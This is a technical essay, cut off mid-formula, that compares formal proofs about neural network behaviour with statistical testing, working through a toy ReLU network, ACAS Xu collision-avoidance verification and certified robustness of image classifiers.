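# Formal bounds on AI behaviour without a probabilistic model, compared with statistical evaluation

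## What it means to bound behaviour without probabilities

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written requirement. Engineers developed it for computer chips, operating systems and cryptographic software, and over the past decade researchers have applied it to neural networks. Statistical evaluation is the more familiar way to check an AI system. Evaluators run the system on many inputs, count the failures, and infer how often it will fail in future. People call both results guarantees, but a proof covers every input in some range regardless of how likely each one is, while a failure rate is meaningful only if the source of the inputs is specified.

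Write f(x) for the behaviour of the system on input x. The two claims are then:

- Universal guarantee: for every x in X, f(x) satisfies S.
- Statistical guarantee: on inputs drawn from D, f(x) violates S with probability less than p, at confidence c.

The input set X contains the inputs or circumstances that the claim covers, and the specification S states mathematically which behaviour is acceptable. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) expresses the universal claim as an implication that if the input lies in one set, the output lies in another. For an image classifier, X might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most some small amount, and S might require the same label for all of them. In the statistical claim, D is a probability distribution over inputs, and the confidence c describes the testing procedure. Someone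 who uses a valid method to make many statistical claims at 95% confidence will be wrong at most 5% of the time.

The universal guarantee needs no D, but it does translate into the language of probability. Suppose no input in X violates S. Then the probability of failure is zero under every distribution on X, because there is nothing to hit. Now suppose a single input violates S. One of the distributions on X yields that input every time, and under it the probability of failure is one. So "f satisfies S on all of X" is the same statement as "the failure probability is zero under every distribution on X", and the worst case over all distributions is either zero or one, with nothing in between. (One can also ask about more than one distribution but fewer than all of them. Such a collection is a credal set, which comes up again with the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal.)

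This is a harsh standard, because a network that fails on one input in a trillion gets the same worst case as one that fails on every input. That seems appropriate if an attacker might search for the bad input, but much less so if nobody will and the failure would do little harm.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, so that the input set is a square of area 4. The network computes

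h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

y = h1 + h2

The function max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a standard component of neural networks. How large can y get?

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2. ReLU is an increasing function, so it maps the range from a to b onto the range from max(0, a) to max(0, b); *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), which describes a verification tool, gives this rule. Hence h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2, and a few additions are enough to show that y lies between 0 and 4 for infinitely many inputs.

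The range from 0 to 4 is an over-approximation, which means it contains every output the network can produce and perhaps some that it cannot. Verifiers can use such sets because the network satisfies a specification whenever everything in the over-approximation does. *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2017) states this as a lemma for networks of this general kind. Interval arithmetic therefore proves "y is at most 4". It cannot settle "y is at most 2", because the computed range contains values above 2 and the method cannot determine whether the network ever reaches them.

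In fact, y never equals 4, because x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 would both have to equal 2, which happens only when x1 is 2 and x2 is 0, outside the square. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats h1 and h2 as if they varied independently. Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a starker example, a network that adds an input to its own negative. The output is always 0, but for inputs between 0 and 1 interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1.

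Albarghouthi also describes shapes that keep track of shared inputs, such as the zonotope, a symmetric shape generated by a few shared variables that each range from −1 to 1. His zonotope rule replaces max(0, z), for z between −2 and 2, with z/2 + 1/2, give or take 1/2. When the rule is applied to both ReLUs and the results are added, the x2 terms cancel, leaving x1 + 1, give or take 1. This lowers the upper bound from 4 to 3, which is still above the true maximum.

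Case splitting gets the exact answer. Each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, and once the verifier has fixed which of these happens, the whole network is linear. Two ReLUs give four cases:

| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | y equals | Largest y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| at least 0 | at least 0 | 2·x1 | 2 |
| at least 0 | at most 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| at most 0 | at least 0 | x1 − x2 | 2 |
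| at most 0 | at most 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network reaches its true maximum of 2 along the entire right-hand edge of the square, where x1 = 1. The difficulty is that a hundred ReLUs allow up to 2^100 cases, roughly a 1 followed by thirty zeros. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) notes that solvers use many heuristics to avoid splitting into cases or to choose which splits to make first.

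A verification method is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always settles whether the property holds. Interval arithmetic and zonotopes are sound but incomplete, while case splitting is both sound and complete on a network like this one. (No method can be both for computer programs in general, a limit called undecidability that matters for formally verified software.) Soundness makes a proof worth having. Incompleteness only leaves some questions unanswered, but that can lead to a safe network being rejected. For example, a regulator who set the limit at 2.5 and accepted only interval or zonotope evidence would reject this network, even though its output never exceeds 2. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports a related worry from participants in a workshop that year for researchers funded by the US National Science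 Foundation, that over-approximating the worst case could make systems so cautious that they end up less safe.

The claim "y is at most 1.99" is false, as anyone can confirm by running the network once on the counterexample x1 = 1, x2 = 0. Instead of retraining the network, an engineer can enforce the limit by adding a last step that outputs y if y is at most 1.99, and 1.99 otherwise. The claim is then true of the combined system for every input. The proof does not involve the network, so the engineer can replace the network without redoing the proof. The added step is a permissive constraint, a rule that fixes which outputs are allowed and leaves the choice among them open, so here the network may still produce any value from 0 to 1.99. Shields, which check the actions of learning agents, apply the same idea to sequences of decisions.

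### A set of possibilities is not a uniform distribution

So far, the description of the inputs has been that x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1. This is a nondeterministic model, which specifies what can happen without assigning probabilities. *Probabilistic Anonymity and Admissible Schedulers* (2007) mentions three things that computer scientists represent with such models: choices left to whoever implements the system, actions of the environment, and incomplete knowledge about the system. A property holds in the model if it holds for every possibility the model allows.

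Saying that the input can be anywhere in the square is much weaker than saying that every point in the square is equally likely. If the inputs are spread evenly over the square, y exceeds 1.99 about 0.25% of the time (in the strip where x1 is above 0.995 and two slivers near the corners, with a total area of about 0.01 out of 4). If they are spread evenly over the left half, the rate is zero, since y never exceeds 1 there. If they are spread evenly along the right-hand edge, it is 100%. The nondeterministic model is compatible with all three distributions. Assuming a uniform distribution because we know nothing doesn't settle the rate either, since the rate depends on which quantity is uniform. If the possible outputs from 0 to 2 were equally likely, it would be 0.5%, twice the rate for equally likely inputs.

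*A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (2024) gives the example of a fair coin and an adversary who tries to match it. The adversary may choose by any method, including flipping a biased coin. If the adversary chooses after the coin lands, the probability of a match can be anything from 0 to 1, but if the adversary has to choose first, it is exactly one half. Nondeterministic choices like the adversary's have no given probability, so theorists who want to compute probabilities fix all of these choices beforehand, which leaves only ordinary chance. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (2020) traces this approach to Pnueli, and to Halpern and Tuttle, who call each way of fixing the choices an "adversary".

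Modellers sometimes leave out probabilities even when the system they are modelling is random. A neural network on parallel hardware can give slightly different outputs from run to run, because the order of additions varies and rounding depends on the order. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) treat the deployed network as returning the set of all outputs with probability above zero, and ask whether every output in the set is acceptable. They do not estimate how often each output occurs, because a guarantee that covers every possible output does not depend on those frequencies.

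### What a run of passes supports

Testing starts from the other end. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of inputs from D, and a tester draws n inputs independently from D. The chance that all n pass is

(1 − p)^n

If p is large, a long run of passes would be a remarkable coincidence. To get a 95% upper limit, find the p at which the coincidence has probability exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

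For any larger p, n passes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n the limit is close to 3/n. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 tests, the exact limit is 0.994% and the rule gives 1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact formula for small clinical studies in which no patient suffers the adverse event. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the first discussion of the rule in the medical literature to 1975.

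The smaller the failure probability p, the more tests it takes to bound it. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite the aviation requirement that a safety-critical function such as flight control fail with probability no more than one in a billion per working hour. If each hour counts as one test, 95% confidence requires about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take over three centuries.

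Suppose a tester checks the claim "y is at most 1.99" on 300 points drawn uniformly from the square. The failure rate is about 0.25%, so the chance that all 300 pass is about 0.9975^300, or 47%. If they all pass, the tester reports that the failure rate is below 1% at 95% confidence. That report is correct even though the claim is false, because a limit on how often failures occur does not settle whether a bad input exists. About 1,200 tests would give a 95% chance of hitting the bad strip at least once, but only because the strip has some width. The claim "y is less than 2" fails only on the edge itself, which has no area, so its failure probability under the uniform distribution is exactly zero even though it is false for infinitely many inputs.

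Testing gives a lower bound on the worst case, while over-approximation gives an upper bound. In a typical run of 300 tests, the largest output will be about 1.99, so the maximum is at least that, and interval arithmetic shows that it is at most 4. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) reports a similar gap for networks that compute operating points for power grids, where the verified bounds on constraint violations are larger than the largest violations in the test sets. Such a gap may come from rare bad inputs that the tests missed, from a loose bound, or from both, and the two numbers alone are not enough to tell which.

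The 3/n bound is "distribution-free", meaning that it holds whatever D is. The tester needs no equation for D and no theory of it, but still needs samples from it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm with the same requirement. It bounds the probability that an AI system's next output contains a kind of failure not seen before, and it requires "sample-access" to a distribution that may itself remain unknown. The paper adds that without assumptions about the distribution, an upper limit computed from no data would have to be 1. This is another form of the zero-or-one result from the start of this section, because without samples from D, the tester cannot rule out a distribution under which every sample is a failure.

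The derivation makes two further assumptions that are easy to break. It assumes that the tests are independent and that each has the same chance of failing. Three hundred rewordings of one question to a chatbot are not 300 independent tests of how it handles questions. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes assuming an equal chance of failure as the simple approach for trials in which time plays no part. The derivation also assumes that the tester fixed n beforehand. A developer who restarts the count after each failure and stops at the first clean run of 300 cannot claim the 1% limit, because even a bad system will eventually produce a clean run. Li, Hays and colleagues address this with a bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it and whenever the developer stops.

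### When the inputs in use differ from the inputs in the tests

Suppose the network passes its 300 tests and goes into service, where x1 turns out to lie between 0.99 and 1, with x2 spread evenly as before. The network has not changed and the inputs are still inside the square, but the entire region where y exceeds 1.99 now takes up half of the inputs in use, so the failure rate rises from 0.25% to about 50%. If x1 is always exactly 1, every input fails.

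This is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system receives in use and those it was tested on. The statistical guarantee remains true for the uniform distribution, but the network's inputs no longer follow that distribution. *Science of Safe AI* lists this among the main weaknesses of probabilistic guarantees, since they rest on assumptions about input distributions that may not hold in practice, and they are brittle when the distribution changes.

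The old tests contain a little information about the new situation, since on average 1.5 of the 300 uniform samples would have landed in the strip where x1 is above 0.99. A tester who knows how the two distributions are related can give those samples more weight, and Li, Hays and colleagues extend their method to tests drawn from a distribution other than the one in use. But the result would still depend on one or two relevant samples, and a tester who doesn't know that the inputs have changed can't apply the weighting.

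Levy and Perl's proposal for certifying AI systems raises the same question. A public authority would set an acceptable failure probability and an operational input domain, and a statistical tool would then compute an upper bound on the failure rate from random samples. The proposal is attractive because the limit is public and the tool needs no access to the model's internals. But the domain alone does not determine the failure rate. For the small network, with the square as its domain, the failure rate of "y is at most 1.99" is 0.25%, 50% or 100%, depending on how one samples the square. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the reliability of statistical verification depends on the sampling method. I think this is more than a drawback, because a certificate of this kind would have to name the sampling distribution for its percentage to mean anything.

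The proof that y is at most 2 still holds after all of this, because it does not depend on where in the square the inputs fall. It does not cover inputs outside the square, such as x1 = 1.2 and x2 = 0, where y is 2.4.

### What every universal guarantee needs

The first requirement is an input set that contains every input the system will receive in use. A larger set gives more protection, but it makes the claim harder to prove, or makes it false. For the network, the range from −1 to 1 might be the physical range of a sensor, in which case the bound of 2 holds as long as the sensor's readings stay within that range. Or the range might have been chosen because it was convenient to analyse.

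Bounding behaviour also requires a specification that captures what people care about. A proof that y never exceeds 2 doesn't establish that 2 is safe, which has to be judged by someone who knows what y controls. Participants in the National Science Foundation workshop discussed notions of safety ranging from "an autonomous car never drives above the speed limit" to "bad things do not happen". The second is closer to what everyone wants, but a verifier can only work with the first, because nobody knows how to write the second as a condition on outputs.

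Finally, the proof is about a mathematical description, which has to match the real system. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of research on computer-controlled physical systems, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) reason that if the model has the property, and the assumptions linking the model to the world hold, then the real system has the property. They extracted 423 such assumptions from 104 papers and found that papers often underspecified those about sensing and perception and rarely stated those about neural components at all. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for a network as a mathematical function and still fail to bound the same network's outputs on actual hardware, where rounding and the order of operations can change the result. Testing the deployed system has an advantage over any proof about a model here, because every trial includes the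 hardware, the rounding and any bugs in the implementation.

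## Collision-avoidance networks for aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks nearby traffic and issues turn instructions, called advisories, when another aircraft comes too close. Researchers have built small neural networks that could replace the core of an early version, and these networks have become one of the most common test cases in neural network verification. They have been studied with both proofs and millions of simulated flights, so the two kinds of evidence can be compared directly.

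### From a score table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu worked out in advance what the aircraft should do in each situation. They used a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to various next states with stated probabilities, and computed a score for every advisory in every state. In flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the best score. The aircraft that carries the system is the "ownship" and the other one is the "intruder". Seven quantities describe an encounter:

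- ρ, the distance between the aircraft
- θ, the direction of the intruder as seen from the ownship
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds
- τ, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The five possible advisories are clear of conflict (COC), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Weak turns are 1.5 degrees per second and strong turns are 3 degrees per second.

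*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) addresses the problem of storing the original table, which took up hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it out by a factor of 180 left 120 million states, which still took up over 2 gigabytes. Older avionics hardware would need something below 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes chose a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of states. A neural network of 2.4 megabytes did so in only about 2%, but took 50 times as long as a table lookup. Julian and colleagues therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and returns five scores.

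An engineer can check a table's entries one by one because there are finitely many. A network also returns scores for all the points between those entries, which are too many to test individually.

### How Reluplex searches for a violation

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, introduced an algorithm that can settle such questions exactly. They applied it to 45 prototype networks with 300 ReLUs each, at a time when dedicated tools could handle only 10 to 20 hidden units. In these networks the best advisory has the lowest score. Their third property concerns an intruder directly ahead and approaching, where the network should not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

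If 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then the score for COC is not the lowest of the five.

To prove this, Reluplex searches for a counterexample. It keeps the conditions on the network's inputs and negates the conclusion, which gives four inequalities requiring the COC score to be no higher than each of the other four scores. It encodes the network as equations, with two variables for each ReLU, one for its input and one for its output. Each ReLU's input is a weighted sum of earlier values, so the only nonlinear constraints are those of the form out = max(0, in).

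The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, starts from an assignment that violates some of the constraints and repairs them in turn. Reluplex extends this method to ReLUs by temporarily allowing a ReLU's input and output to violate the ReLU function. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network in which one ReLU receives x, another receives −x, and the output y is the sum of their outputs. They ask whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x lies between 0 and 1. All variables start at 0.

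1. y is too small, so the algorithm sets it to 0.5.
2. y must equal the sum of the two ReLU outputs, so the first ReLU's output rises to 0.5.
3. That ReLU now has input 0 and output 0.5, so its input rises to 0.5 as well.
4. Its input must equal x, so x becomes 0.5. The second ReLU's input becomes −0.5, and its output correctly stays at 0.

Every constraint now holds, and x = 0.5 is the answer. The algorithm found it without working through the on and off cases of each ReLU separately.

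Reluplex sometimes has to split a problem in two. For example, it might need to check whether y can reach 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Each ReLU can output anything from 0 to 1, so the ranges alone don't rule this out, and the repairs keep repeating because no solution exists. Reluplex therefore splits the problem after a set number of repairs to the same ReLU (five, in the ACAS Xu experiments). If the first ReLU passes its input through, then x is at least 0, the second ReLU outputs 0, and y equals x, which is at most 1. If the first ReLU outputs 0, then x is at most 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. Since y can't reach 1.5 in either case, this proves that no such input exists.

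One split fixed both ReLUs in this example. In larger networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs fixed all the others, because each split tightens the ranges of the variables that depend on it.

### What the checks found

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and others on just one. The times below are totals for the checks that finished.

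| Property | Networks | Proved | Violated | Timed out | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: COC score stays below a limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 109.6 |
| 2. Distant, much slower intruder: COC never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23.0 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not COC | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away but slower: not COC | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
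| 5. Intruder near, from the left: strong right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: COC | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50.1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: COC or weak left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11.1 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 27.7 |
| 10. Intruder far away, after strong left: COC | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

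Reluplex ran 171 checks in about ten days of computing, producing 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 timeouts. Property 3 took around 11 minutes and 1,240 splits per network, although 300 ReLUs allow 2^300 combinations of active and inactive states. Reluplex did not finish checking property 7, which covers the entire operating range of its network.

The counterexample to property 8 exposed a fault in the network, which disagreed with the table it was meant to reproduce. Simulations had already suggested this, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 revealed a problem with the property itself. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so COC can score worst even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers judged this acceptable.

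A specification is easy to get wrong in this way, or to change by accident. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), which bounds the probability of a violation instead of determining whether one exists, describes property 2 as requiring that the network not choose COC. The original property requires only that the network not rank COC last. COC is normally the right advice when the intruder is distant and slow, so a network proved to satisfy the 2026 wording would normally give the wrong advice in that situation.

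The proofs themselves also have a gap. The algorithm is sound and complete in theory, but the program used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. The program measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations from the originals when the error grew too large. Katz and colleagues say these checks increase confidence but do not guarantee soundness.

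### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

Katz and colleagues also prove that the problem Reluplex solves is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether a given ReLU network has an input for which the input and output satisfy given linear constraints. It is in NP because running the network on a proposed input quickly shows whether the constraints hold. It is NP-complete because a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

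The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause comes out true. Write true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not C" becomes 1 − C. For a clause with parts q1, q2 and q3, a single ReLU computes

1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

which is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the output constraint requires the total to be n. (A few extra ReLUs force each input to be close to 0 or 1.) An input that meets the constraint exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every such puzzle.

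The theorem is about the worst case as networks grow, so it does not imply that any particular network is hard to verify. The networks in the proof have one input for every letter in the puzzle, while the ACAS Xu networks have five inputs however many ReLUs they contain. The theorem also does not rule out fast methods that are sound but incomplete, such as interval arithmetic. It does suggest that proofs will be harder to check than counterexamples, because no known method gives a short certificate for every network that no counterexample exists.

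In practice, the choice of algorithm has mattered a great deal. Katz and colleagues gave five general-purpose solvers eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours each. Two of the solvers answered none, and the best answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Verification times for the ten properties originally ran from seconds to days, with some checks never finishing. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) allows 116 seconds for each of its 186 ACAS Xu checks. (Many newer tools lean on bound propagation, which matters most for image classifiers.)

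### Why proofs about the network leave the aircraft out

Property 3 holds for all 42 networks on which it was required, but it does very little to prevent a collision. The aircraft in its input set are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at roughly 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in under a second. In that time a strong turn moves the ownship less than 30 feet sideways. If the two aircraft are at the same height, they will pass within 500 feet, a near mid-air collision, whatever the network advises. An advisory would have to come much earlier to help. The property is still worth checking, because "Clear of conflict" would be a glaring mistake even this late.

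Proving a broader version, that the network always commands a turn when an intruder is ahead at any distance, would still not rule out a collision. A network could satisfy this specification by alternating between strong left and strong right every second. The aircraft's heading would then stay within 3 degrees of where it began, and it would fly more or less straight into the intruder.

Engineers call a property of a single network output "open-loop". Collision avoidance is a "closed-loop" property, because each advisory changes the aircraft's position, which determines the next advisory. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues list the cumulative effect of many decisions among the main obstacles to verifying such systems. A proof about the whole system needs a model of how the aircraft moves and what the intruder may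 do, and the ten properties include neither. Katz and colleagues knew this and hoped to combine their method with earlier work that identified regions where collisions cannot occur.

### Searching backwards from collisions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove the closed loop safe. To make the proof as easy as they reasonably could, they assumed perfect sensors, an ownship that follows every advisory exactly and immediately, an intruder that flies straight, and constant speeds for both aircraft. Each encounter begins outside the system's range of 60,760 feet, about ten nautical miles. The ownship can fly at any speed from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder at any speed from 0 to 1,200. They checked for collisions once a second.

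Their method starts at the collision and works back in time.

1. Before each run of a network, round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid. The network then receives only finitely many inputs, and the verifier can run it on each one instead of reasoning about ReLUs.
2. Divide all possible near mid-air collisions into cells. The first attempt used 1,267,200 of them.
3. For each cell and each possible last advisory, compute where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. The turn rate is constant within that second, so this calculation is exact.
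4. Run the networks that could have been in control at that moment, and keep only the grid states in which they would have issued that advisory.
5. Repeat until no earlier states remain, which means that the collision cannot happen, or until the aircraft are out of range, which gives a complete path from a legitimate start to a collision.

Bak and Tran then replay any such path on the original networks without rounding. If the collision disappears, they make the grid finer and search again. They prove that this process ends either with a safety proof for the rounded system or with a collision in the original one.

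It usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one case a slow ownship met a fast intruder, and although the networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, there was too little time to avoid it. In a more worrying case, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In a third, which lasted 159 seconds, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. The switch came as the angle θ wrapped round from −π to π, which are the same direction but far apart as inputs to the network.

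The generous assumptions make these collisions more convincing evidence. Any realistic model would have to include an intruder that flies straight, so a failure against one is also a failure in the larger model. But favourable assumptions make proofs less convincing, because each one excludes circumstances that the real aircraft may meet.

Bak and Tran did prove a narrower result, that the rounded system is safe against every intruder speed in the range when the ownship flies at 1,000 feet per second or more. The proof took 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes. The guarantee did not hold for ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and they found a collision in the original system at 964.1. The proof applies to the system with rounding, but an engineer could make it apply to a real aircraft by including the rounding step in the software. The networks would then behave like a large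 lookup table again, without the table's storage requirements.

### What the simulations measured

The statistical evidence comes from encounter models. Analysts use radar recordings of real flights to estimate how aircraft manoeuvre and how often they meet at various angles, speeds and heights, then draw simulated encounters from those estimates. Separate models cover traffic that controllers are likely to keep apart and aircraft that fly without transponders or by visual rules. An encounter model supplies the distribution D. Analysts who use it assume that future traffic will resemble the recorded traffic, which is a substantial assumption for unmanned aircraft that may fly in new places and new ways.

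Julian and colleagues ran 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise. The table led to a near mid-air collision in 1.472 of every 10,000 encounters. The first set of 45 networks did about 25% worse, at 1.846. After two changes to the training, the final set reached 1.451, slightly better than the table. If every encounter counts equally, the difference is 21 near mid-air collisions in 10 million encounters, and two independent runs at this rate would typically differ by more than that through chance alone. Both systems flew the same encounters, which reduces the effect of chance, but it still seems fairer to call the final networks about as safe as the table than to call them safer.

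Regulators usually want a risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Julian and colleagues report only the probability with the system, so their results show how the networks compare with the table but not how much either one helps. A system with a low risk ratio can still cause collisions. If a system cut collisions from 100 to 10, the ratio would be 0.1 whether those 10 were among the original 100 or the system had caused all of them. Bak and Tran make this point about the case in which the networks turned the ownship back into danger.

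Simulations also account only partly for human behaviour. In *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, Stroeve criticises validation studies for paying limited attention to sensor errors and to differences in how pilots respond.

Bak and Tran tested whether more simulation could have found the collisions that the backward search found. They drew encounters evenly from the whole operating range, under the same ideal assumptions as their proof. When the aircraft stayed at the same height, a batch of 1.5 million simulations contained 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft began at different heights, the average was 0.07, so about 93% of such batches would contain none. A tester whose batch contained no collisions could correctly report a collision rate below 2 in a million at 95% confidence. The simulations also missed the less obvious cases. In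 150 million runs at different heights, no collision involved an ownship faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964.

Collision rates depend heavily on the distribution of encounters. Spacing encounters evenly over the operating range gives about 0.11 collisions per 10,000 same-height encounters, less than a tenth of the figure from the encounter model. Sensor noise and manoeuvring intruders account for some of the gap, but the evenly spaced set also includes many encounters in which the aircraft would never have come close to each other.

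### Where the problem stands

These 45 networks are not safe in closed loop over the full operating range, so even better tools could not prove them safe. The networks compress an early prototype of ACAS Xu, so the same collisions may not occur in other versions. It is still an open question whether someone can repair the networks and then prove the repaired system safe. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range so that turns can begin earlier, or adding a "do not turn" advisory, since "clear of conflict" leaves the ownship free to manoeuvre into danger.

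No full-range proof for a repaired system seems to have appeared by late 2026. The ACAS Xu checks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* are still the ten open-loop properties from 2017, and *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* studies one of them. Earlier closed-loop proofs covered easier cases. One group verified a simplified relative of ACAS Xu, with both speeds fixed, in 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of the larger networks safe at the same two speeds in about a minute, so computing power is probably not the main obstacle.

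The assumptions about the intruder are harder to choose. If the intruder is faster than the ownship and tries to hit it, there may be no advisories that would prevent a collision. A universal guarantee therefore has to exclude some intruder behaviour, and someone has to decide how much. Assuming that the intruder flies straight at constant speed is too narrow for real traffic, but allowing every manoeuvre it can physically make would render the guarantee false.

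Researchers disagree about how to proceed. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, hold that such networks cannot be certified for aircraft unless exhaustive verification shows them to be safe. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, doubt that a perfect learned component exists for any real application, and would rather prove statistical guarantees about components and work out what they imply for the whole system. Their doubt is reasonable for networks with millions of inputs or neurons, but less persuasive for a controller with five inputs, where the backward search found the collisions and proved that a restricted version has none.

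## Image classifiers under small changes to the input

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs with physical meanings, so engineers could write down acceptable advisories for whole regions of the airspace. A classifier for 32-by-32 colour pictures has 3,072 inputs, and nobody knows how to write a condition on them that is true exactly when the picture shows a cat. Researchers therefore take one image whose label they know and try to prove a weaker property, that the network gives the same label to every image close to it.

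This property is local robustness. A classifier f is locally robust at the image x, with radius ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in which each pixel value differs from that of x by at most ε.

Researchers call this set of images an epsilon-ball, although with this measure of distance it is a box. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, so ε = 2/255 lets every value move by up to two steps, which people rarely notice. Even if values can change only in whole steps, the ball can contain 5^3072 images, a number with more than 2,000 digits. Some of them may be adversarial examples, slightly altered images that the network gets wrong.

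### What certified accuracy measures

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* gives figures for six networks whose developer trained them to be robust and easy to verify. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds to check each of the 10,000 test images per network. The CIFAR-10 image dataset has ten kinds of object, and TinyImageNet has 200.

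| Dataset and ε | Network | Correct | Certified | Timed out | Certified plus timed out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
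| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The figure of 66.04% combines both kinds of claim. It rests on 6,604 universal guarantees, each covering every image in one ball, but the percentage itself is a statistical estimate. If new photographs come from the same source as the test images, the verifier could certify between about 65.1% and 67.0% of them, at 95% confidence. The existing proofs will almost never cover a new photograph, because it would have to fall inside one of the 6,604 balls. Running the verifier on that photograph without knowing its true label could show only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct.

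Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. The wide network in the second row labels more images correctly than the standard one, but its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, so it may be the more robust network.

### Bounding a network with straight lines

Interval arithmetic gave a loose bound for the two-input network in the first section because it ignored the inputs that the ReLUs share. Linear bound propagation keeps track of them by placing each ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z can range from l (below zero) to u (above zero), then

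α·z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

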